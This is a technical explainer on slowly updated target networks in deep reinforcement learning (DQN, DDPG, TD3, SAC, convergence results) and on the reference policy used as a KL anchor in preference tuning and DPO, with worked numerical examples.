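# Slowly moving target networks in reinforcement learning and what they imply for preference tuning

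## Two jobs for a slowly updated copy of a network

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Deep RL does this with neural networks, and many of its methods keep two versions of one network. Training changes the *online network* at every step, and a delayed copy follows it. Preference tuning, the stage of language-model training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer, also uses a second copy, which limits how far the model in training can move. Most developers freeze that copy for the whole run, though some newer methods update it. Deep RL has used moving copies since the mid-2010s, and its researchers have learned a good deal about how fast to update them. Those lessons may not apply directly to preference tuning, because the second copy does a different job there.

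### A copy that supplies values

An RL problem has a *state* (the situation the program is in), an *action*, and a *reward*, a number received after the action. A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that is 15 steps ahead counts as 0.86. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. A *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy.

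Waiting for the whole return before correcting an estimate is slow. Many methods therefore use *bootstrapping*, which the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes as updating estimates partly from other learned estimates, before the final outcome is in. The simplest version trains the estimate V(s) for the current state s towards

r + γ V(s′)

where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The second term comes out of the same network that training is busy changing.

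Unlike in ordinary regression, every update to the network here also changes the labels, which can make training diverge. Suppose one parameter w sets both values, with V(s) = w and V(s′) = 2w, every reward is zero, and training only ever sees the step from s to s′. The right answer is w = 0. But at w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the target for V(s) is 1.98, so the update increases w, which increases the target further, and w grows without limit. The overview attributes this kind of divergence to the fact that bootstrapping methods, which build targets from their own estimates, typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

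A *target network* is a delayed copy of the online network that takes over the second term. The deep Q-network (DQN), DeepMind's Atari-playing method, trains its Q-function towards

r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′ and the bar marks the copy. Gradients do not flow into Q̄. While the copy stands still so do the labels, and for a time the problem is plain regression. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), which replaced DQN's occasional copying with a gradual one, describes the gain in much the same terms: learning values becomes more like supervised learning, for which robust methods exist. It also names the price, which is that a delayed copy slows the spread of new value estimates.

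The overview calls the target network a heuristic, and the toy case supports this description. With the copy frozen at 1, w settles at 1.98. When the copy is then updated to that value, w settles at 3.92. Each stage converges, but the sequence diverges because the copy only slows the feedback between w and its target.

### A copy that supplies an anchor

In preference tuning, the language model itself is the policy. The state is a prompt x, the action (in the simplest treatment) is a whole answer y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe, RLHF, in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers so that it follows instructions, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, they collect human judgements about which of two answers is better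 and fit a *reward model* r(x, y) to them. Finally, they run RL, in which the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. Many current models are also trained with RL on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The reward model's score does not depend on the policy's own estimates, so the feedback loop from the toy case does not arise. (Some RL algorithms for this stage also train a value network, but the second copy of the language model plays no part in computing its targets.) The danger is instead that a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and a policy that maximises the score without restraint soon produces text unlike that data. Lambert's examples of the results include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematics that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer. This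 pattern, in which true quality falls while the learned reward still improves, is called *over-optimisation*.

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for departing from a *reference policy* π_ref. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts x and over answers y drawn from π, and β is the weight on the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt it is

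KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the reference splits its probability 50–50 between two answers and the trained policy splits it 90–10, the divergence is 0.37 in natural logarithms. Swap the two policies and it becomes 0.51, so KL is not a true distance and the order matters. The order used here charges heavily for probability placed on text that the reference makes very unlikely. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so in practice training samples answers from π and averages the logarithm of the ratio.

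*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives three purposes for the penalty: to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, to preserve the variety of its outputs, and to prevent *collapse* onto a single high-reward answer. According to Lambert, the penalty is still the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026, and its reference is usually static, most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also gives the SFT model as the normal choice. The reference is then also the *starting model*, so the penalty acts directly on *drift*, the growth of the divergence between the trained policy and the model it started from. With a moving reference, the penalty measures the policy's distance from the copy, while drift is still measured from the starting model.

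This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts by dividing the objective by −β, which turns it into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. This expression equals the logarithm of π divided by π_ref · exp(r/β). Dividing that denominator by Z(x) gives π* and changes the expression only by log Z(x), which does not depend on π. The problem is therefore to minimise KL(π ‖ π*), which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π*.

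So the optimal policy is the reference, reweighted by reward. For example, suppose the reference gives 1% probability to an answer with reward 1 and 99% to an answer with reward 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the better answer's probability to 2.7%, which is hardly an improvement. At β = 0.1, it raises it to 99.6%. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

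Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of the 2023 paper, uses the same solution to skip both the reward model and the RL. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The paper models human choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The logistic function σ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Only the difference of rewards counts, so the awkward term with Z(x), which is the same for both answers, cancels. Putting the trained policy π in the place of π* and fitting by maximum likelihood leaves the DPO loss:

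L = −E log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The average now runs over a stored dataset of prompts x, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The weight β is the same as before. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank in the wrong order. In the paper's experiments, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

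For each pair, this loss uses only one number from π_ref, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities it gives to the two answers. If the reference is frozen, that number is constant, and a developer can compute it for the whole dataset before training starts. Training normally begins with π equal to π_ref, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair. The loss falls as π comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the reference does.

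### How old the copy is

Two rules for refreshing a copy cover most of the practice. A *hard update* overwrites the copy with the online network every K steps, K being the copy interval. A *soft update* moves the copy a little at every step:

θ̄ ← (1 − τ) θ̄ + τ θ

where θ stands for the parameters of the online network, θ̄ for those of the copy, and τ is the *mixing rate*. Other names for the soft update are Polyak update and exponential moving average, or EMA. Some authors quote the share kept instead of the share added, so the 0.999 that the overview gives as typical corresponds to τ = 0.001. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) spells out the two ends of the range: τ = 0 never moves the copy, and τ = 1 makes it identical to the online network, which amounts to having no copy. The ordinary frozen reference policy of preference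 tuning sits at τ = 0.

The *lag*, the average age of the copy in training steps, gives a common measure for comparing the two rules. After a hard update, the copy's age rises from 0 to K − 1 before the next update resets it, so the lag is (K − 1)/2, or about K/2. A copy interval of 10,000 steps therefore gives a lag of about 5,000 steps.

What counts as a step needs watching, though. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) counts its interval of 10,000 in parameter updates, and the figure of 5,000 applies as it stands. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) also uses 10,000 steps but trains the network only once every 4 steps. If both counts refer to the same steps, the copy there goes 2,500 updates between refreshes and its lag is about 1,250. (To add to the confusion, that paper writes τ for the interval.)

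For soft updates, unrolling the rule shows that the copy is a weighted mixture of every past version of the online network. The newest version has weight τ, the one before it τ(1 − τ), the one before that τ(1 − τ)², and so on. Multiplying each age by its weight and adding up gives

lag = (1 − τ)/τ

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) calls this lag the average's centre of mass and writes it as 1/(1 − share kept) − 1. *VaDar* (2026) applies τ = 0.005 at every gradient step, which gives an average lag of 0.995/0.005 = 199 steps. At τ = 0.6 the average lag is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 steps, about a three-hundredth as long. If soft updates come only every M steps, the lag is M(1 − τ)/τ + (M − 1)/2, which reduces to the soft-update formula when M = 1 and to the hard-update formula when τ = 1.

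A hard copy and a soft copy with equal lag can still differ. The hard copy is an earlier version of the network, while the soft copy is a blend of past versions and may match none of them. Much older versions also still contribute to the blend. At τ = 0.005, about 37% of it comes from versions more than 199 steps old.

Lag also doesn't determine how far apart the two networks are, since that depends on how fast the online network is changing. This issue arises in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026), where the copy has another job, generating training samples for a GFlowNet, a network that learns to sample objects in proportion to a reward. The paper's analysis can use a condition that keeps the gap between the copy and the online network in proportion to the online network's updates, but Polyak averaging alone does not guarantee this.

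### Polyak's other average

The name "Polyak averaging" is ambiguous because it also refers to an older procedure. Polyak–Ruppert averaging takes the successive parameter settings of a noisy optimisation, called iterates, and returns their mean as the final answer. The standard reference is Polyak and Juditsky's *Acceleration of stochastic approximation by averaging* (1992), which papers about target networks still cite, including *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The averaging doesn't affect training and is meant to cancel noise in the last few (or few thousand) steps.

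A target network feeds back into training at every update, so changing its mixing rate changes the path the online network takes. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) calls this feedback arrangement "Polyak averaging", and most deep RL papers do the same. The soft update can even produce the plain mean of all iterates so far, if τ shrinks as 1/t, where t counts the steps. But a theorem about the mean as a final answer doesn't establish what happens when the next update depends on that mean. Similarly, evidence that averaged weights make a better finished model doesn't show that they make a better target or anchor.

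### From targets to anchors

When training with a target network succeeds, the online network and the copy end up agreeing on values that satisfy the same equation as they would without a copy. The copy affects whether training converges and how long it takes. A reference policy, however, is a factor in the solution itself, so changing π_ref changes the best policy, even for a perfect optimiser. Freezing the reference policy permanently is therefore a standard choice, while doing the same to a target network would leave the online network one bootstrapped step away from its initial guesses, which is useless.

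Deep RL's findings about slow copies concern instability, meaning training that oscillates or diverges, in a setting where the copy does not define the goal. Does a lag that steadies a value estimate also steady a policy anchored to the copy? How do drift and the variety of outputs change once the anchor starts to move?

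## The periodic copy in deep Q-networks

Before DQN, RL with neural networks had a poor record. In the early 1990s, the program TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon about as well as the best humans. But according to Parr's *DQN and Atari Games* (2025), attempts over the next 20 years to repeat that success on other problems often produced bad policies or weights that went to infinity. DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2013 and 2015, then learned many Atari games with the same design and training parameters. One of its changes to older practice was the target network.

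### DQN's update and its ablation

DQN takes the last four frames of a game as its state and outputs one Q-value for each of 18 joystick and button positions. It mostly plays the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one. It stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a large memory, and at regular intervals it draws a random batch from that memory to train on. For each transition in the batch, the target network supplies the label y = r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′), as before, and the online network takes a gradient step towards it:

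θ ← θ + α (y − Q(s, a)) ∇Q(s, a)

Here α is the step size and ∇Q(s, a) is the gradient of the online network's estimate with respect to its parameters θ. After K of these steps, a hard update overwrites the copy, and all the labels change at once.

Training from such a memory is called *experience replay*. Hessel (2021), in the lecture *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains that it is used because stochastic gradient descent assumes independent samples, while consecutive moments of a game are strongly correlated. Drawing at random from a long memory weakens the correlation.

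In 2015 Mnih and colleagues tested replay and the target network by removing one or both. Parr reproduces the scores for five games, rounded to whole points.

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
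| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Adding the target network to replay raised the score in every game, by 21% in Enduro, about a third in Breakout and Space Invaders, and 82% in River Raid. In Seaquest the score more than tripled. But replay alone scored higher than the target network alone in every game except Seaquest, and in Breakout the target network without replay scored only 10.

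The table has one score per setting and no measure of spread, so the larger gains in River Raid and Seaquest deserve more weight than the 21% gain in Enduro. The scores also measure only how well the program plays. A program can play badly because its value estimates have diverged or because it learns slowly, and the ablation doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard RL textbook uses the term *deadly triad* for three ingredients that together can make value learning diverge. *Function approximation* means that one set of parameters serves many states, so correcting one value also shifts others. Bootstrapping feeds those shifted values back into the labels. *Off-policy learning* means training on data from a different policy than the one whose values are being estimated, and that data may rarely include the states whose values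 have shifted.

The toy case from the previous section, with V(s) = w and V(s′) = 2w, has all three. Suppose s′ leads back to itself with zero reward. A program that trained on its own path would pass through s′ many times for each visit to s, and every pass would train 2w towards γ · 2w, lowering w. Training only on the step from s to s′ leaves out these corrections, and w grows.

DQN also has all three. Replay even makes the data more off-policy, because the memory holds transitions from many past versions of the policy. Yet DQN learned the games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) tested how often the triad does harm in practice. They trained 336 variants of DQN, combining four ways of computing the label, three lengths of return, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the memory. They ran each variant three times on 57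 games for about 20 million frames.

Van Hasselt and colleagues test for instability by checking whether value estimates exceed the largest possible true value. The program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 no true value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 in absolute value. They call it *soft divergence* when an estimate exceeds this bound.

A second network can keep the labels stable and reduce overestimation, and the four kinds of label separate these two effects. Overestimation arises because taking the maximum over several noisy estimates tends to select an action whose estimate happens to be too high. *Double Q-learning* reduces this bias by having one network choose the next action and the other evaluate it.

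Plain Q-learning, which uses the online network both to select and to evaluate actions, gave unrealistic values in 61% of runs. Hessel, a co-author of the study, gives the other shares in the lecture. Using the copy for both, as DQN does, reduced the share to 14%. Splitting selection and evaluation between the two networks, which corrects for overestimation, gave 33% when the online network did the evaluating and 10% when the copy did. So a separate network for evaluation helped with or without the correction. The correction itself reduced the share substantially when the online network did the evaluating (61% to 33%) but only slightly when the copy did (14% to 10%).

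No run in the study produced unbounded values. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Soft divergence was still associated with poor play, though some Q-learning runs with values around 1,000 played reasonably well, which suggests that the actions were still ranked correctly.

Less bootstrapping also made unrealistic values much less common. An *n-step return* adds up n actual rewards before using an estimate. Among plain Q-learning runs, 94% had unrealistic values with one-step returns and 21% with ten-step returns. The best-scoring setting in the study combined ten-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling with plain Q-learning, which uses no copy. A copy did not fully protect against more strongly off-policy data. When van Hasselt and colleagues made the sampling increasingly favour transitions with large errors, the share of runs with unrealistic values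 under double Q-learning rose from 2% to 23%.

Every run with a copy refreshed it every 2,500 moves. The network trained once every four moves, so there were 625 updates between copies and the average lag was about 312 updates. The study is good evidence that a copy reduces instability, but it does not compare shorter and longer intervals.

### Training as a series of regressions

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, analyse the interval between copies. They treat training as a sequence of copies, each computed from the last by K gradient steps on a regression with fixed labels, and ask whether this sequence converges. They call this procedure "partially fitted policy evaluation". At K = 1, the procedure is ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning. As K grows, each stage comes closer to solving its regression exactly. In practice,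 a target network falls between these extremes.

Their bound on the error from one copy to the next mixes the two extremes. The ordinary TD part has weight

|1 − αλ|^(K−1)

where λ is a curvature of the regression loss, with low curvature meaning a direction in which the regression learns slowly. If the curvature is positive in every direction and α is small enough, this weight shrinks towards zero as K rises. It follows that if the sequence of exact regressions shrinks the error at every stage, some finite K makes the actual procedure converge too, even where TD learning diverges.

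The result holds for constant step sizes, which are common in practice. The error then falls geometrically at first, but noise in the samples keeps it from reaching zero. A smaller α lowers the level at which the error stops falling. Fellows and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the step size constant until progress stops, and then reducing it.

They tested the claim on a well-known problem that Leemon Baird constructed in 1995 to make TD learning diverge. All rewards are zero, and a linear value function can represent the correct values. The training data cover every state equally often, although the policy under evaluation goes straight to one state and stays there. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the parameters diverged at K = 1. They diverged more slowly at K = 5 and K = 10, and converged at K = 500 and above.

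### A case that the copy repairs

A problem with two weights is enough to show how this can happen. Let V(s) = φ(s) · w, where φ(s) is a pair of numbers, or *features*, describing the state. The matrix Φ averages the products of the current state's features with each other, and Φ′ averages the products of the current state's features with those of the next state. If e is the error in the weights (their distance from the solution), the average TD update is

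e ← e + α (γΦ′ − Φ) e

With a copy whose error is ē, it becomes

e ← e + α (γΦ′ ē − Φ e)

If Φ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, and γΦ′ has rows (1.5, 1) and (−0.2, −0.15), then γΦ′ − Φ has rows (0.5, 1) and (−0.2, −0.25) and eigenvalues 0.125 ± 0.244i. The real part is positive, so under plain TD the error spirals outwards at any step size.

If each regression runs to the end before the copy changes, the online network stops moving when Φe = γΦ′ē, so each regression multiplies the error by Φ⁻¹γΦ′. This matrix has the rows (1.5, 1) and (−2, −1.5), and its eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5. Its square is a quarter of the identity matrix, so every two copies cut the error to a quarter, an average factor of one half per copy.

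A single copy can still increase the error temporarily. An error of (1, 0) becomes (1.5, −2) after one copy and (0.25, 0) after two. The theorem of Fellows and colleagues requires every stage to shrink the error, so it doesn't cover this example. For a linear problem, the eigenvalues determine exactly whether repeated copies converge, and the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary.

The difference between the two procedures comes from the entry 0.1 in Φ. The second feature is weak in the training data, so its weight learns ten times as slowly as the first. Under plain TD, the first weight keeps changing in response to a second weight that has barely moved. A frozen copy keeps the labels fixed while the second weight catches up. An exact regression multiplies the TD update by Φ⁻¹, which evens out the two speeds, and the eigenvalues of Φ⁻¹(γΦ′ − Φ) are −0.5 and −1.5, both negative.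 Numerical analysts call a problem with such unequal speeds *poorly conditioned*, and a target network can repair this defect.

The interval K between copies needed for the error to shrink depends on the step size. At α = 0.1, the error grows by about 1.3% per step when K = 1 and by about 0.6% per step when K = 10. It shrinks in the long run when K is 32 or more. It shrinks fastest per step at around K = 175, where each interval removes more than three-quarters of the error. At K = 1,000, the regressions are practically exact, but the error only halves every 1,000 steps.

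The same example shows why the copy stops helping when step sizes decay. With K fixed at 100, the error falls by about 38% per interval when α = 0.1 but grows by about 1.2% when α = 0.001. At the smaller step size, 100 steps barely move the online network away from the copy, so their combined effect is almost the same as that of 100 plain TD steps. Fellows and colleagues prove this in general: if the step sizes tend to zero in the usual way and K stays fixed, stability depends only on the plain TD update, whatever the value of K. The copy's effect therefore depends on how far the regression gets before the copy changes. Lag in training steps is a fair proxy for this only while the step size is constant.

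### A case that it only slows

Return to the values w and 2w, with zero rewards, training only on s, and γ = 0.9. The label for V(s) is 0.9 · 2w̄ = 1.8w̄, where w̄ is the copy's weight. Each step moves w a fraction α of the way to that label. K steps starting from w̄ therefore multiply the weight by

1 + 0.8 (1 − (1 − α)^K)

For any α between 0 and 1, this factor is more than 1 at every K, and it rises from 1 + 0.8α at K = 1 towards 1.8, the value for an exact regression, as K increases. A longer interval gives more growth per copy but fewer copies. Over 1,000 steps at α = 0.1, the weight grows by a factor of about 10³³ with K = 1, 10¹⁸ with K = 10, 357 with K = 100 and 1.8 with K = 1,000. A short run with a long interval could easily look stable even though the weight is diverging.

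This example, from a 1997 paper by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, has only one weight, so there are no unequal speeds to even out. Solving the regression exactly moves the weight away from the solution, so solving it more thoroughly doesn't help. Van Hasselt and colleagues also point out that the weight still diverges, at a pace set by the copying period. In a lecture, Hessel more optimistically describes the target network as breaking the feedback loop at the heart of the triad, but in this case it only lengthens the loop.

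One remedy is to penalise large weights. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves convergence for linear methods that use a slowly moving copy with soft updates. The proof also requires a *ridge penalty* (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) and two projections that keep the parameters within bounds. In the toy case, a ridge penalty of weight η changes the result of each regression from 1.8w̄ to 1.8w̄/(1 + η), so any η above 0.8 makes the sequence converge. It converges to the right answer here only because that answer is zero; otherwise the penalty shifts the solution.

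Fellows and colleagues try to avoid that cost with a penalty that vanishes whenever the online network and the copy agree. They state that some penalty of this kind can always make the sequence of exact regressions converge. In the toy case, however, any such penalty changes the curvature of the regression loss from 1 to some number h and the multiplier from 1.8 to 1 + 0.8/h, which exceeds 1 for every positive h. A sufficiently negative h brings the multiplier below 1 in absolute value, but then the regression loss has no minimum, and gradient descent on it diverges.

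Giving the value function more learnable parameters can also help. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second parameter u to the toy case, so that the values became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the estimates first exploded and then recovered to the correct value of zero. Many of their Atari runs followed a similar course. This may partly explain why deep networks, which have millions of parameters, diverge much less than the textbook examples suggest. However, their larger networks were if anything less stable under plain Q-learning (67% of runs were unstable, against 53% for small networks).

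### How long to wait between copies

The question of the best interval is easiest to answer in *tabular* Q-learning, where every pair of state and action has its own entry and no update spills over into another. The deadly triad can't arise there. The interval still matters, as Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) show in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*. (Their "frequency" is the interval K, so a higher frequency means rarer copying.)

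Their argument starts from the *Bellman operator*, the rule that turns one table of Q-values into the next:

(TQ)(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the possible rewards and next states. Suppose two tables differ by at most d in any entry. Their maxima over a′ then also differ by at most d, and so do the averages of those maxima. The rewards are the same for both tables and cancel, which leaves a difference of at most γd. The operator is therefore a *contraction*: each application brings any two tables closer by a factor of at least γ in their worst entry. One of the two can be the true table Q*, which the operator leaves unchanged. So applying T repeatedly from any starting point leads to Q*.

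The toy case shows how function approximation can destroy this contraction in the network's values, even though it still holds for the labels the network is trained to fit. At w = 1 the values are 1 and 2, so the worst error is 2. If s′ leads back to itself, an exact Bellman update would make both values 1.8, and the worst error would fall by the factor 0.9. But a regression trained only on s sets w to 1.8, and the shared weight then raises V(s′) to 3.6.

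In a table, nothing interferes in this way, and the only remaining problem is noise. The program doesn't know the averages in T and has to estimate them from samples. Each interval between copies is one such estimate. If Eₙ is the worst error in the copy after n intervals, then on average

Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γEₙ + ηₙ

where ηₙ is the error that the regression leaves behind. In the analysis by Weissmann and colleagues, that error falls roughly as 1/√K.

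If γ = 0.9 and every interval leaves an error of 0.1, a copy with an error of 10 gives a bound of 9.1 for the next copy, and the leftover error hardly matters. Once the error reaches 1, the next bound is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the bound stops falling. Halving that floor requires halving the leftover error, which takes four times as many steps per interval. With a short interval, learning is quick at first and then stalls, while a long interval wastes early samples on fitting labels precisely when they are still far off.

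The best schedule therefore starts with short intervals and lengthens them. An error left behind in interval j passes through all the later contractions, and each of them shrinks it by some factor μ. Weissmann and colleagues take μ = (1 + γ)/2, a little above γ to allow for the imperfect regressions. With N intervals in all, the task is to minimise the total number of steps ΣKⱼ while holding the final error, which is proportional to Σ μ^(N−1−j)/√Kⱼ, at a given level. Setting the derivatives in proportion gives

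Kⱼ ∝ μ^(2(N−1−j)/3)

so each interval is longer than the one before by the factor μ^(−2/3). At γ = 0.9 this is about 3.5% per copy, which doubles the interval roughly every 20 copies. At γ = 0.99 the doubling takes about 200.

In the worst case, a growing schedule improves on the best constant interval by only a logarithmic factor in the number of samples. Its benefit was clearer in experiments. On a small grid world with 50 random seeds, constant intervals of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps showed the predicted trade-off, with short ones levelling off early and long ones converging slowly. The growing schedule avoided both problems. Weissmann and colleagues also trained DQN on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, replacing the usual Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent to stay close to the theory. Runs with short intervals sometimes failed entirely, those with medium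 intervals learned fast and then stalled, and those with long intervals learned slowly but succeeded. Lengthening the interval during training helped runs that started with a short one and did not harm those that started with a long one. The theory covers neither neural networks nor Adam, so for ordinary DQN the growing schedule is a reasonable guess supported by a little evidence.

This use of decaying step sizes doesn't contradict the finding that a copy doesn't help when step sizes decay, because there the step size shrinks over the whole run while K stays fixed. Weissmann and colleagues shrink it within each interval and reset it after every copy. They also lengthen the intervals over time, so that each regression progresses far enough for its result to be worth copying. They outline another rule that updates the copy as soon as an estimate of the regression's error falls below a threshold,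 rather than after a set number of steps, and give a first test of it on the grid world.

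## Polyak averaging in actor-critic methods, and methods that drop the copy

DQN can take the maximum over next actions because an Atari game has at most 18 of them. A robot arm has infinitely many possible torques, and searching for the best one at every update would be too slow. *Actor-critic* methods therefore train another network to choose the action. The *actor* μ(s) outputs an action, and the *critic* Q(s, a), a Q-function like DQN's, estimates its value. Training moves the critic's estimate towards a bootstrapped label and adjusts the actor's parameters to raise that estimate. These methods made the soft update common in deep RL.

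### Soft updates in DDPG, TD3 and SAC

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the method of *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, keeps copies of both networks and trains the critic towards

r + γ Q̄(s′, μ̄(s′))

DDPG's target actor and target critic follow their online networks with τ = 0.001 at every step, which gives a lag of 999 steps. The DDPG paper reports that training the critic consistently without divergence required both target networks.

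The DDPG experiments also included control runs that kept the replay memory and normalisation layers but had no copies. Scores on 26 simulated physics tasks were scaled so that random actions earn 0 and a planner with full access to the simulator earns 1. The average score across tasks was 0.72 with the copies and 0.22 without, and the copies helped on 25 of the 26. The best scores from five runs were much closer, averaging 1.08 with the copies and 0.86 without, which suggests that DDPG without copies could often learn a task at least once, but not reliably. On one reaching task, for example, the best scores were 0.996 with the copies and 0.995 without, but the averages were 0.92 and 0.29.

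*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) examines what the copies do and introduces TD3, an improved version of DDPG. Its analysis starts from the fact that no update fits its label exactly. If each estimate misses its label by an error δ, unrolling the recursion shows that the critic learns the expected discounted sum of r − δ instead of the sum of r. With γ = 0.99, a constant error of 0.1 per step adds up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A slow copy leaves time for the regression to reduce δ before the error enters the next labels.

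An experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, compared mixing rates of 1 (no copy), 0.1 and 0.01, which give lags of 0, 9 and 99 steps. When the policy was fixed, the value estimates converged to similar levels at all three rates, although they were more volatile without a copy. When the actor was learning from the critic, fast-moving copies led to highly divergent values. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic overrates, and those actions are then used to compute the critic's labels. In this experiment, bootstrapping became unstable only when the policy was also exploiting the critic's errors.

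The copy did not solve the overestimation problem. Double DQN uses the online network and the copy as two separate estimates, but this helped little in actor-critic methods because the actor changes so slowly that both give nearly the same values. TD3 instead trains two critics and uses the smaller of their copies' estimates in the label. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed this minimum but kept the slow copies, the average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah.

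*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced SAC, an algorithm that rewards the policy for randomness as well as return. In the original version, a separate network learns state values, and only that network has a target copy. Tests on Ant showed that a large τ can make training unstable and a small one can make it slow. A fairly wide range of values was suitable, and τ = 0.005 worked for every task. A variant with a hard update every 1,000 gradient steps performed comparably on all tasks except the most difficult humanoid task, where the soft update learned fastest. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because on the simpler robots the hard-update runs took four gradient steps per move, while the soft-update runs took one.

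| Method | Networks with a copy | Update rule | Lag (critic steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Actor and critic | τ = 0.001, every step | 999 |
| TD3 | Actor and both critics | τ = 0.005, every second step | about 400 |
| SAC | State-value network | τ = 0.005, every step | 199 |
| SAC, hard updates | State-value network | Full copy every 1,000 steps | about 500 |

SAC also used a lower learning rate than the DDPG and TD3 critics (0.0003 against 0.001), so its copy probably trails by even less than the lags suggest. Both update rules are still in use. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) uses hard updates in SAC and in all its variants that have target networks.

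### Conditions for convergence

These experiments found mixing rates that work, but they don't establish whether a slower copy is always safer. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) studies this question for Q-functions that are linear in their weights. The setting resembles the previous section's two-weight example, and Φ and Φ′ mean the same thing here. In Q-learning, Φ′ also depends on which next action has the highest estimate, so it can change whenever the copy does.

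For any one choice of next actions, let A = Φ⁻¹γΦ′, the matrix by which an exact regression multiplies the error. Lee shows that K gradient steps with a frozen copy multiply it by

A + (I − αΦ)^K (I − A)

where I is the identity matrix. At K = 1 this is plain Q-learning. If the step size α is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Φ, the second term vanishes as K grows, and only A remains.

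Because the matrices can change during training, checking the eigenvalues of each one is not enough. For example, one matrix might have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and another rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Applying either one repeatedly turns any error into zero within two steps, but alternating them can multiply an error by 4 every two steps. Lee therefore uses the *joint spectral radius*, the fastest long-run growth factor per step over all possible orders of the matrices, which is 2 in this example. If it is below 1, the error shrinks to zero whatever order the matrices come in.

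Lee's main result is that if the exact-regression matrices have a joint spectral radius below 1, then every sufficiently long copy interval converges, and so does every sufficiently small positive mixing rate. With a small τ, the online network settles near Aē, where ē is the copy's error, before the copy has moved much. Each step then changes the copy's error to roughly

(1 − τ) ē + τ A ē

If A shrinks errors by a factor of η (in a suitable norm), this step shrinks them by a factor of 1 − τ(1 − η), which is less than 1 for any positive τ. At τ = 0 the copy never moves, so its error remains. The theorem covers training without sampling noise and needs no ridge penalty or projection, so the limit is the exact solution. It proves that a threshold for τ exists but doesn't give a practical value.

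Near τ = 1 this argument fails, because the online network has no time to settle before the copy moves. The copy is then almost identical to the online network, and the relevant condition is that plain Q-learning has a joint spectral radius below 1. Lee proves that this condition is sufficient for all τ close enough to 1, provided each step updates the online network before the copy. If the copy is updated first, it stays one step behind even at τ = 1.

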